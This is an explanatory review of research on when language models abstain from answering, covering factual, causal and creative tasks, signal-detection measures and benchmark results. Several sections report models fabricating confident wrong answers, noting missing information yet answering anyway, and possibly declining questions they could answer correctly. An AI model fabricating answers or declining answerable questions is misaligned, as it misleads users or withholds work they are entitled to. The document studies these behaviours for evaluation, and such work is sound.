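# Does a language model's ability to abstain depend on the task? Factual questions, causal reasoning and creative writing

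## What is abstention, and what would make it a stable property of a model?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large body of text and uses them to reply to what a user types. It can reply fluently to almost any prompt, even when it has no good basis for an answer. If a user asks where an obscure engineer was born, the model may name the wrong town in the same tone it uses to name the capital of France. Researchers call such fabrications hallucinations. One remedy is abstention, which means the model withholds a definite answer because its knowledge, or the evidence in the prompt, does not support one. It may write "I don't know", name the missing information, or ask the user for it.

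Much of the research on abstention uses questions with short, checkable answers, but people also use the same models to interpret data and write stories. A model that abstains properly on trivia may not abstain when the data cannot support a causal claim. If abstention is a stable property of a model, a developer can measure it once, on the task that is easiest to test, and rely on the result elsewhere. Otherwise, each use needs its own test. Determining which is true requires careful definitions, because a model's abstention rate can change between tasks for reasons unrelated to how well it separates questions it should answer from questions it should not.

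### Abstention, refusal, hedging and error

A model abstains when it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. This can look exactly like a refusal, in which the model declines a request because of a rule or a possible harm. A model that refuses to explain how to pick a lock, for example, may be able to explain it. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, and list missing evidence, false premises, underspecified problems and limits of knowledge as grounds for abstaining.

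*Know Your Limits*, a survey of the research by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention more broadly, as any refusal to answer a query, including safety refusals. This definition is sensible for people who build chatbots and have to manage every kind of non-answer, but it works poorly for studying stability. Safety training could make a model decline more medical questions without changing how often it declines trivia questions, and that difference would have nothing to do with gaps in knowledge or evidence.

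Hedging is different again. A hedged reply gives an answer and attaches a signal of doubt, as when a model writes that a bridge "probably" opened in 1932. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses the word in this sense. The model has still committed itself. One might hope that readers could treat a hedge as a weak abstention and discount the answer, but hedges that models produce unprompted turn out to be a poor guide. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge at all. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so hedging did carry some information. It carried very little: its AUROC was 0.56. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect.)

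A wrong answer makes a false or unsupported claim. When an item calls for abstention, evaluators count any definite answer as wrong, even if it sounds plausible.

Some replies fall between these cases. Wen and colleagues use the term partial abstention for replies that disclaim any answer and then offer a guess. Evaluators grade such in-between replies differently. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a second language model as judge and instructs it to count making assumptions or pointing out a flaw in the question as abstention. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests models that operate software tools, is stricter. It counts only an explicit refusal or request for clarification at the end, and it fails a model that carries out the action while voicing doubts. A reply that answers under a stated assumption could therefore count as abstention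 under the first rule but not the second. If two tasks are graded by different rules, part of any measured difference in abstention between them comes from the grading.

### Two reasons to abstain

A model may lack the knowledge to answer a question even though someone has written the answer down. A larger model might answer the same question correctly, and would be right to answer rather than abstain.

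The question may also have no answer that anyone could support from the prompt alone. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) divides these cases further. In some, an answer may exist but the supplied evidence does not contain it, as in SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the accompanying passage. In others, the question assumes something false, and the right response is to challenge that assumption. In still others, a formal rule excludes every possible answer, as when a prompt asks for an odd number divisible by four.

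The two reasons for abstaining require different test designs. If a question has no supportable answer, every model should abstain, so the test author can label the question in advance. If the model lacks the knowledge to answer, the correct label depends on the model as well as the question, so the evaluator must first find out what that model can answer. If a test mixes the two cases without recording which is which, evaluators can't tell which one accounts for a low score.

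Wen and colleagues build both reasons into a framework that many later papers use. It assesses each decision from three perspectives: the query (is it ambiguous, incomplete, or beyond what anyone could know?), the model's knowledge (how likely is its answer to be right?) and human values (would answering compromise safety, privacy or fairness?). Each perspective yields a score between 0 and 1. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. Otherwise, the system's designer chooses a function to combine the scores, perhaps a weighted average or a set of cut-offs, and the system can abstain partially. The query and knowledge perspectives correspond to the two reasons above, and the values perspective mostly covers refusal. Since the designer may choose a different function for each application, the framework does not require a single underlying faculty and is compatible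 with a model that abstains differently on different tasks.

### Three families of task

A task family is a group of tasks with the same kind of correct output. Factual question answering, causal reasoning and creative generation have different standards for a correct answer, so they also differ in when a model should abstain.

An answer to a factual question is right when it matches an established fact. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) use questions such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The answer is Sugeno. A model whose training data didn't include this fact should say that it doesn't know.

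A causal question asks why something happened or what would happen if somebody changed something. Suppose a company finds that departments with heavy use of AI tools are also more productive, and a manager asks whether buying more licences would raise productivity. The departments may differ in other ways, productive ones may adopt tools sooner, and the company has no comparison group. An answer to a causal question is right when it follows from the data together with defensible assumptions. When these don't determine the answer, statisticians say the effect is not identifiable, and the right response is to withhold the causal claim and explain what is missing. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, built six scenarios of roughly this kind, about AI adoption and organisational outcomes, in which withholding judgement is the correct answer. Many older benchmarks supply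 the causal structure and all the numbers, so they test whether a model computes an effect correctly but not whether it recognises when an effect is not identifiable.

Creative writing has no reference answer. Suppose a user asks for a toast for their sister's wedding that retells how she met her husband. Many different toasts could satisfy the brief and read well. Creative writing usually calls for invention, but this user wants a true story and hasn't supplied it. A model that makes up a meeting in a Lisbon bookshop is fabricating, as it would be if it made up an award winner, and it would do better to ask how the couple met.

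Formal definitions of when to abstain are hard to apply to creative writing. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a question as answerable when the context supports exactly one answer. If the context supports no answer, or more than one, the question is under-specified and the model should abstain. This works for arithmetic problems, but applied literally, it would require the model to abstain from every request for a sonnet, because an enormous number of sonnets would be acceptable. A usable definition for creative work would need a test such as whether the request and its materials suffice for at least one acceptable text. The label "should abstain" therefore rests on a different test in each task family, and an evaluator comparing the families has to defend all three tests.

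### Detecting, deciding, expressing

To abstain, a model must first detect that it may be unable to answer, which requires something in its processing to differ between questions it can answer and questions it cannot. It must then determine whether its uncertainty is large enough to justify withholding an answer. Finally, it must express that decision in words that a reader or grader will recognise as an abstention.

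Psychologists have long separated detecting from deciding, which they describe as monitoring one's own thinking and controlling what one does about it. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to language models. Kumaran and colleagues use a similar two-stage scheme, in which a model forms a confidence signal and then compares it with a threshold. For language models, expression should be a separate step because their decisions take effect only through text.

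Models sometimes notice that a problem lacks information but answer it anyway, and this happens often enough to measure. Gu and colleagues used a judge model to check whether models noted missing information in the reasoning they write before answering. After the researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking with rewards for abstaining on under-specified problems, it noted the gap in its reasoning on 77.8% of such problems but abstained in its final answer on only 63.6%. It therefore noted that something was missing and still answered on at least 14% of the problems. For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 64.7% and 52.7%. In a benchmark that recorded only final answers, these cases would have looked like failures to notice the missing information.

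Some experiments test the deciding step by changing the stakes. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave three models simple two-way judgements, such as whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and stated in some prompts that one answer carried a high risk. The models generally became more reluctant to give the risky answer, but their ability to tell the two kinds of sentence apart changed reliably in only 4 of 27 comparisons. The tasks did not involve abstention, but this is the pattern we would expect if detection and decision are separable. In *Represented but misread* (2026), manipulating response bias shifted the decision threshold in all 14 comparisons where the models' response rates had room to move, and shifted the ability to discriminate in 3. The paper concludes that the threshold is a property of the model and prompt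 together.

The way a model expresses abstention can vary even when the rest of its abstention behavior does not. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), three open models (OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3) almost never declared an abstention in the first sentence of a reply, but they did abstain later in the reply. A rule-based grader therefore recorded almost no abstentions for them.

Okumura found that four leading models withheld a causal claim in 91.7–100% of trials when the prompt framed a correlation as a matter for academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7–18.3% when it asked for practical advice about the same correlation. A one-sentence request to reconsider the judgement in causal terms then restored caution in 71.4–100% of cases. Okumura concludes that the advisory setting suppresses the expression of caution but that the capability survives. The recovery makes it unlikely that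 the models completely failed to detect the problem, though the follow-up prompt also hinted at what to look for. It does not show which later step failed. The same results would follow if a request for advice raised the amount of doubt a model needs before it withholds a claim, or if it left that decision unchanged but led the model to omit the caveats from its text.

A model can therefore be stable in one step and vary in another. The clearest example is *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of when models act, for instance by calling a software tool, and when they hold back. It measured how well 44 open models distinguish actions that the situation warrants from actions that it does not, and how much evidence each model needs before it says yes. It then compared 18 of the models on four outside benchmarks. The ranking by ability to distinguish agreed with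 three of the four. Readiness to act carried over less well. Its correlation was close to zero on three benchmarks, and the correlation of 0.51 on the fourth depended on three models. Judged only by how often they acted, the models would have seemed inconsistent from task to task, even though their ability to distinguish warranted from unwarranted actions was fairly consistent.

### How to measure it

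Each scored item calls for either an answer or abstention, and the model either answers or abstains, so there are four possible outcomes. Abstention recall is how often the model abstains on items that call for abstention. The false abstention rate is how often it abstains on items it should answer. Abstention capacity is how well a model abstains where it should and answers where it should. Measuring it requires both rates, because a model that always abstains has perfect recall even though it never gives an answer.

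Definitions of abstention recall vary. A simple one is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Wen and colleagues also include in the denominator any answerable questions that the model got wrong, on the view that it should have abstained on those too. If a model abstains on 60 of 100 unanswerable questions and gives wrong answers to 20 answerable ones, its recall is 60% by the simpler definition and 50% (60 out of 120) by theirs. Their version mixes gaps in the model's knowledge with unanswerable questions, which makes it awkward for comparing tasks of unequal difficulty.

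Coverage is the share of all items that the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, show why the two should be considered together. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Counted over all questions, the first model answers 4.95% correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. We can't tell from these figures which model is better at choosing which questions to skip, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.

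A risk–coverage curve plots a model's risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, against its coverage, the share of questions it answers. An evaluator ranks the answers by confidence, withholds the least confident first, and records the risk at each level of coverage. A lower curve is better, and the area under it summarises the whole range. A model that decides for itself when to abstain gives only one point on this plot, so a fair comparison holds coverage equal. Even at equal coverage, a model can have lower risk either because it gets more questions right or because it is better at withholding its wrong answers. Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong, and it withholds 20 answers, 15 of which were wrong. It is left with 25 errors in 80 answers, a risk of 31%. If further training corrects five of those errors, risk falls to 25%, though the model is no better at withholding.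 Zhang and colleagues call these two abilities answering ability and distinguishing ability. Separating them matters when comparing types of task, because a model may have lower risk on questions about films than on causal inference only because it knows more about films.

For comparing tasks, the most useful tool is signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals. Picture each item as producing some amount of doubt in the model. Items that call for abstention produce more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap. The model abstains whenever doubt passes a threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. The threshold, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from the two rates:

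d′ = z(recall) − z(false abstention rate)

c = −½ [z(recall) + z(false abstention rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the model abstains equally often on both kinds of item. A higher c means it takes more doubt to make the model abstain.

Now consider an invented model on 200 factual and 200 causal items, half of which call for abstention in each case.

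| | Factual items | Causal items |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains where it should | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Abstains where it should not | 10 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Coverage | 65% | 84% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.51 | 1.29 |

For the factual items, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28. Their difference, d′, is 1.53, and minus half their sum, the threshold, is 0.51. For the causal items, z(0.30) is −0.52 and z(0.02) is −2.05, so d′ is still 1.53 but the threshold is 1.29. The model therefore separates items it should abstain on from items it should answer equally well in both tasks. It needs more doubt before it abstains on causal questions, which halves recall but also reduces false abstentions from 10% to 2%. Recall alone would wrongly suggest that the model is half as good at abstaining on these questions. If false abstentions had stayed at 10% while recall fell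 to 30%, d′ would have dropped to about 0.76, and the lower recall would have reflected a weaker ability to separate the items.

The higher threshold still makes the model perform worse in practice. Even if the model correctly answers every answerable item it attempts, risk rises from 31% (40 unsupported answers out of 130) to 42% (70 out of 168). Overall accuracy, with correct abstentions counted as successes, falls from 75% to 64%. A prompt that asks for more caution may fix a threshold, but poor discrimination needs a better model or better information. Dong and colleagues found the reverse pattern in real models, with different behavior producing nearly the same score. On the same tool-use benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.65 and 0.64, one because it rarely called the tool even when it should have, the other because it called it most of the time.

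Benchmarks that pair items avoid some of this. In Liu and colleagues' AgentAbstain, each of 263 tasks has two nearly identical versions, one that the model should carry out and one that it should not, and the model scores only when it gets both right. A model that always acts scores zero, as does one that never acts. Paired scoring still combines discrimination with threshold, because a model that distinguishes the two versions well will fail some pairs if its threshold is badly placed.

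Several cautions apply to d′ and c themselves:

- Signs depend on what counts as the signal. Dong and colleagues treat acting as the signal, so a high c in their results means a model that holds back. With abstention as the signal, a high c means a model that answers.
- The formulas assume that doubt follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. If it does not, a change of threshold alone can alter d′.
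- Small counts make d′ jumpy. With one false abstention on the causal items, d′ would be 1.80, and with four it would be 1.23. At zero the formula gives infinity, and researchers make a small correction to the counts, as in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026).
- The threshold is relative to each test's own items. Dong and colleagues stress that on ordinary benchmarks, where people simply label the items yes or no, c has no common zero. The gap between 0.51 and 1.29 might therefore come from a shift in the model's caution or from a causal test whose items all raise less doubt.

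Another weakness of measures based on a model's stated confidence is that they usually score how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which depends partly on how hard the task is. Servajean and Servajean compared the ordinary measure, an AUROC, with one that corrects for performance on the task. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the AUROC differed significantly across the three tasks but the corrected measure did not, so these two models can look stable or unstable depending on the statistic. For Mistral-Medium-2508, both measures varied.

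### Three hypotheses

With the measures in place, there are three ways the facts could turn out.

One hypothesis is that models have a single general capacity for abstention. Models that discriminate well on factual items would then do so on causal and creative ones, and the ranking of models would be much the same across tasks. Thresholds could still differ between tasks, as in the worked example, so uneven abstention rates would not refute this hypothesis.

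Another possibility is that each task family has its own capacity for abstention. A model's d′ on factual questions would then predict little about its d′ on the others, after controlling for how strong the model is overall. Without that control, a strong model that beats a weak one on all three families would look like evidence for a general capacity for abstention, when the result might only reflect general strength.

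The third is a shared component with task-specific parts. Scores would correlate imperfectly across task families, and some models would do markedly better or worse on one family than their overall level predicts. Statisticians call this a model-by-task interaction, meaning that the differences between models change in size, or even direction, from task to task. Work on models' internal activations points to a related kind of partial overlap. One example is *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares abstention across the three perspectives of Wen and colleagues' framework.

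Some findings don't distinguish between the hypotheses, even if they seem to favour one. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) tested 20 models on six kinds of self-monitoring, and no model came first on all six. This could reflect specialisation, but it could also occur if one capacity lay behind every score, because noise will change the top rankings when several models score within a few points of one another. Noise also weakens correlations between tests, which makes a general capacity look like several separate ones.

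Results can also vary within a single type of task. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) measured how much information a model's confidence carries about whether its answer is right, using factual trivia questions sorted by subject. For Gemma-2, the figure ranged from 0.079 in the weakest subject to 0.275 in the strongest, and science and technology was the weakest subject for all four models tested. A difference between factual and causal questions therefore means little until it is compared with the differences among factual questions.

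In their survey, Wen and colleagues asked whether abstention could be a "meta-capability", a skill that transcends particular tasks or domains, and found researchers divided. R-Tuning, which introduced a method for training models to decline questions outside their knowledge, argued that the skill does not depend on the task. Another group reported that models trained to abstain struggled to do so in new domains. Later benchmarks such as AbstentionBench, which pools many kinds of unanswerable question, allow broader comparisons. One candidate explanation for uneven results is supervision density, roughly how much training signal each kind of task gives a model about when to abstain. Wen and colleagues' question is about what training could achieve, while stability is about how existing models behave. Models might show three separate capacities today because nobody has trained them on all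 three kinds of task together, and a general capacity might still be possible.

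## How well do models abstain on factual questions?

Abstention is easiest to test on factual questions, because they have an answer key. An evaluator can ask a model each question twice, first requiring an answer and then allowing it to decline. When the model declines, it has either avoided an error or lost a correct answer, depending on whether its first answer was wrong or right. This method does not work when a task has no reference answer, as in creative writing, or when the data do not determine the answer, as in many causal questions.

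Kumaran and colleagues made this comparison with 1,000 hard factual questions from a test called SimpleQA, which they converted to multiple choice with four options. In the second round they added a fifth option, declining to answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave these replies:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to answer | 637 | 363 | – |
| Could decline | 300 | 134 | 566 |

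With the option to decline, GPT-4o gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer correct ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. If it had declined at random, accuracy would have stayed near 63.7%, so it was only slightly better than chance at choosing which questions to decline. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although they all had one, and this probably made the model decline more often.

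### How often do current models guess?

The most useful figures for current models come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, ranging from law to software engineering. Models answer without search tools. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model gives each reply one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

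The test's best-known statistic is its hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator of the hallucination rate is every question the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined. The rate can therefore be very different from the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 8. Its hallucination rate is 60% (12 out of 20), although only 13% of the answers it gives are wrong (12 out of 92). A model that answers 20 correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 68 has a rate of 15% (12 out of 80), although 38% of its answers are wrong (12 out of 32).

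The leading models' rates differed widely in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (the effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers). The firm's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives 4% for Carbon at medium effort. More reasoning may make Carbon more likely to guess, but the firm changed the question set in October, so the two Carbon figures may not be comparable.

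The most accurate models are not the ones that guess least. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard with 79% of questions correct and a net score (percentage correct minus percentage incorrect) of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly and gave a partial answer or declined on the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, is roughly 57%. GPT-6.2 Astra, which is second on accuracy, also has a hallucination rate above 50%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

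A low hallucination rate can also come from needless caution. AA-Omniscience asks each question once and lets models decline, so it can't show how many of the declined questions a model would have got right. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, for a rate of 50%. If it also declines 10 of the questions it had got right, its rate falls to 40% (20 out of 50), even though it still gets 20 wrong. This may be happening with the Gemini models. The third-place model on the leaderboard has a net score of 64, so a model below it with a hallucination rate of 4% can have answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2. Either the Gemini models don't know the other facts, or they know some of them and decline anyway.

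The net score only partly discourages extreme caution. Jackson and colleagues reported that only three of 36 models scored above zero in November 2025, and that the best scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Fable 5.2's score of 67 is a large improvement, especially because Artificial Analysis has since removed the questions that had become too easy.

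Other organisations use the term "hallucination rate" for different figures. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the rate for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at 51%. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that early versions of OpenAI's launch post for the same model gave 4.2%, and that the post gave 2% later that day. A published rate is little help in judging how well a model abstains unless the reader also knows the denominator and the set of questions.

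How cautious a model should be also depends on the task. Artificial Analysis (2025) defended its penalty for guessing by arguing that a model should never make up facts, whereas in work such as coding a new feature, an attempt that might fail is still useful. If that is right, a good model would decline factual questions at a lower level of doubt than coding tasks, and its abstention rates on the two would differ by design.

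### Does a model's confidence determine whether it abstains?

Benchmark scores show how often models decline, but not why. Kumaran and colleagues investigated the reasons in four phases, using GPT-4o and three open models. They measured confidence in the first phase, before giving the models the option to decline, so that the option could not affect the measurement.

The researchers measured the model's confidence in two ways. First, they took the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. They rescaled these probabilities using a separate set of 1,000 questions, so that answers given with 70% confidence would be right about 70% of the time. Second, they showed the model its own answer in a separate step and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

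In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with the option to decline. GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted whether it would decline. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered its chance of declining by about 12 points, and at about 77% confidence it was equally likely to answer or decline. The researchers also tested other possible influences, such as the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, and how closely it matched text that a search could retrieve. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these.

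Even so, GPT-4o made poor use of its confidence. On the separate set of questions, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. A rough calculation suggests that if it had declined the 56.6% of questions on which it was least confident, it would have got more than 90% of the rest right, instead of the 69.1% it actually got. The calculation assumes that confidence follows a bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones.

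The third phase tested cause and effect with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a network's internal activity while it processes a prompt. The pattern was the average activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on 25 high-confidence questions minus its average on 25 low-confidence ones. The model declined 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering toward high confidence.

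Steering had much less effect on how well the model chose which questions to decline. At the low-confidence extreme, the model declined nearly two-thirds of the questions and answered 59.2% of the rest correctly. At the high-confidence extreme, it answered almost every question, and its accuracy on those was 53.7%, only 5.5 points lower.

This experiment is partly circular. The researchers picked high- and low-confidence questions using the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to decline. The resulting pattern of internal activity therefore partly encodes a tendency to decline or not, and adding it would be expected to change how often the model declined. The experiment shows that this activity controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the activity represents only confidence in the answer.

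In the final phase, the researchers told the models how confident they had to be to answer. GPT-4o declined more often as the required confidence rose, but it was far more cautious than instructed. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any required level below 80%. Instead, it was as likely to decline as to answer when the required level was about 46%.

Given the same questions and no stated threshold, the four models declined between 27% and 82% of the time. A fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, declined only 4% of the time, too rarely for the researchers to analyse. In all four models, the probability of the chosen answer and the model's own confidence rating each helped predict abstention, even after accounting for the other. The ratings did so even though they were the worse guide to whether an answer was right, so abstention depends on more than the probability of the chosen answer.

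### Why one threshold is not enough

All of Kumaran and colleagues' questions had correct answers. People also ask questions that have no answer or that assume something false, and for these a model's confidence in its answer is a poor guide. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, showed this with five open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. The main test used SelfAware, a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions. For each question, Wagner recorded how confident the model was in its answer. Wagner also trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to read from the network's internal activity whether the question was answerable. These are the average scores for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, in standardised units:

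| Type of question | Answer confidence | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, and the model answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, but the model answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates correct answers from everything else, but it barely distinguishes questions the model got wrong from unanswerable ones. The answerability score identifies the unanswerable questions but hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The other four models showed much the same pattern.

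This is why a single threshold on either score fails. A confidence threshold high enough to block most unanswerable questions also blocks many questions that the model would have answered correctly. A threshold on the answerability score blocks unanswerable questions while losing few correct answers, but it lets through most of the model's wrong answers, because the questions themselves are answerable.

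Wagner measured what share of a model's correct answers each system let through while answering no more than 15% of the unanswerable questions and no more than 50% of those the model would get wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, a confidence threshold that met both limits let through only 31% of the correct answers. Requiring a minimum on both scores let through 75%. A formula that combined the two scores into one number let through 81%, so a system needs both kinds of information but not necessarily two separate cut-offs. These percentages are rough because that part of the test had only 16 correct answers.

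The answerability score is also weaker than its results on SelfAware suggest. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions there almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99. But a classifier that saw only the words of each question, with no access to any model, reached 0.87, because the two kinds of question differ in style and subject. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. On CREPE, the words-only classifier reached only 0.59, and the answerability score fell to between 0.69 and 0.73. Answer confidence did no better than 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, because the models were about as confident when answering questions with false premises as when answering sound ones.

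Asking a model to point out false assumptions did not solve this, because the instruction mainly lowered the model's threshold for objecting. Under an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B challenged none of the false premises. When Wagner added the instruction, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound questions. When Wagner gave the instruction only for questions that the probe flagged, the model was much more selective, challenging 42% of false premises and 14% of sound questions.

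Wagner's models are small by current standards, and larger ones may be better at detecting false premises. The result still limits what we can conclude from AA-Omniscience, because every question on that test is designed to have a single correct answer. A model with a low hallucination rate on it might still answer a question about an event that never happened.

### How much does abstention vary between subjects?

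*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* gives full results by subject, which show how much models vary within ordinary trivia. Each figure is the share of uncertainty about whether an answer is right that is removed by knowing the model's confidence. The scale runs from 0, where confidence is useless for predicting whether the answer is right, to 1, where it predicts this perfectly. The models never declined a question in this study, so the figures measure how useful their confidence could be for deciding when to abstain, rather than how well they abstain.

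| Model | Science and technology | Geography | History and politics | Sports | Arts and literature | Pop culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.256 | 0.284 | 0.297 | 0.269 | 0.324 | 0.331 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.244 | 0.350 | 0.314 | 0.345 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.148 | 0.184 | 0.192 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.303 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.079 | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.127 | 0.191 | 0.275 |

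Across all subjects, Llama-3-8B-Base answered 47.8% of questions correctly, but 74.0% of the half on which it was most confident. Gemma-2, whose confidence was the least informative, improved less, from 62.7% to 80.1%.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct's confidence was two and a half times as informative on trivia questions about sports as on those about science. If its confidence were half as informative on causal questions as on factual ones, that gap would be smaller than the gap between sports and science.

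The ranking of the models was partly stable across subjects. Gemma-2 came last in every subject. Llama-3-8B-Base came first in four, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct beat it on pop culture and sports. So only some of what makes a model's confidence informative seems to carry over between subjects.

The table comes from the paper's third version, which corrected a serious scoring error. In earlier versions, the automatic scorer often marked a correct answer wrong when it appeared inside a longer sentence. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because the models' replies differed in length. Those versions reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. After the correction, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13.3 points and it dropped from first to third on informativeness. The reported pattern weakened on TriviaQA and disappeared on a second set of questions.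 The weakness in science and technology remained and now applies to all four models. In the previous version, Gemma-2's weakest subject was geography.

The new scorer still makes mistakes. A human check of replies from seven models found that 18.4% of the answers it rejected were correct, and that the error rate varied by a factor of 2.4 between models. Small differences in the table may therefore not be real. The check also shows that an answer key does not guarantee accurate grading, even for short trivia questions.

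### Do models know their limits better as they learn more facts?

Models answer many more factual questions correctly than they did a few years ago. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that most of this progress came from teaching models more facts rather than making them better at recognising what they don't know. They suspect that teaching models to recognise what they don't know is much harder, and that models may never perfectly separate their true answers from their false ones.

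Their argument depends on the difference between calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy on average. It discriminates well if it tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to withhold. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The four models in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* scored 0.76 to 0.85.

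Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model would have to discard 52% of its correct answers, or about 390 of the 750 it would get right on 1,000 questions. With an AUROC of 0.85 it would still lose about 28%, and the loss would fall below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. They call this loss a "utility tax" and suggest that AI companies are often unwilling to accept it, so their models keep guessing.

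The 52% comes from a simulation, but GPT-4o had a similar result in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. It lost 53% of its correct answers (337 of 637) and still answered 13.4% of the questions wrongly.

The evidence is mixed on whether better discrimination is possible. Yona and colleagues discuss the objection that models may already contain the information needed to tell true answers from false ones, and that researchers need better tools to extract it. Wagner's results give this some support. Probes of internal activity predicted whether an answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.64 in the 2-billion-parameter model, but 0.88 and 0.86 in the two largest. But Kumaran and colleagues got only 0.59 from the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, which is larger than any of Wagner's models. Yona and colleagues doubt that a single internal signal of truth exists for all the obscure facts a model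 might be asked about.

Recent benchmark results are a better reason to question their account. According to Artificial Analysis, the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. If OpenAI had only made the model more cautious, it would probably have lost some correct answers too. The published scores can't rule out that it did lose some and made up for them by learning new facts. To settle the question, an evaluator would have to make both models answer every question and check which of their abstentions had avoided a wrong answer.

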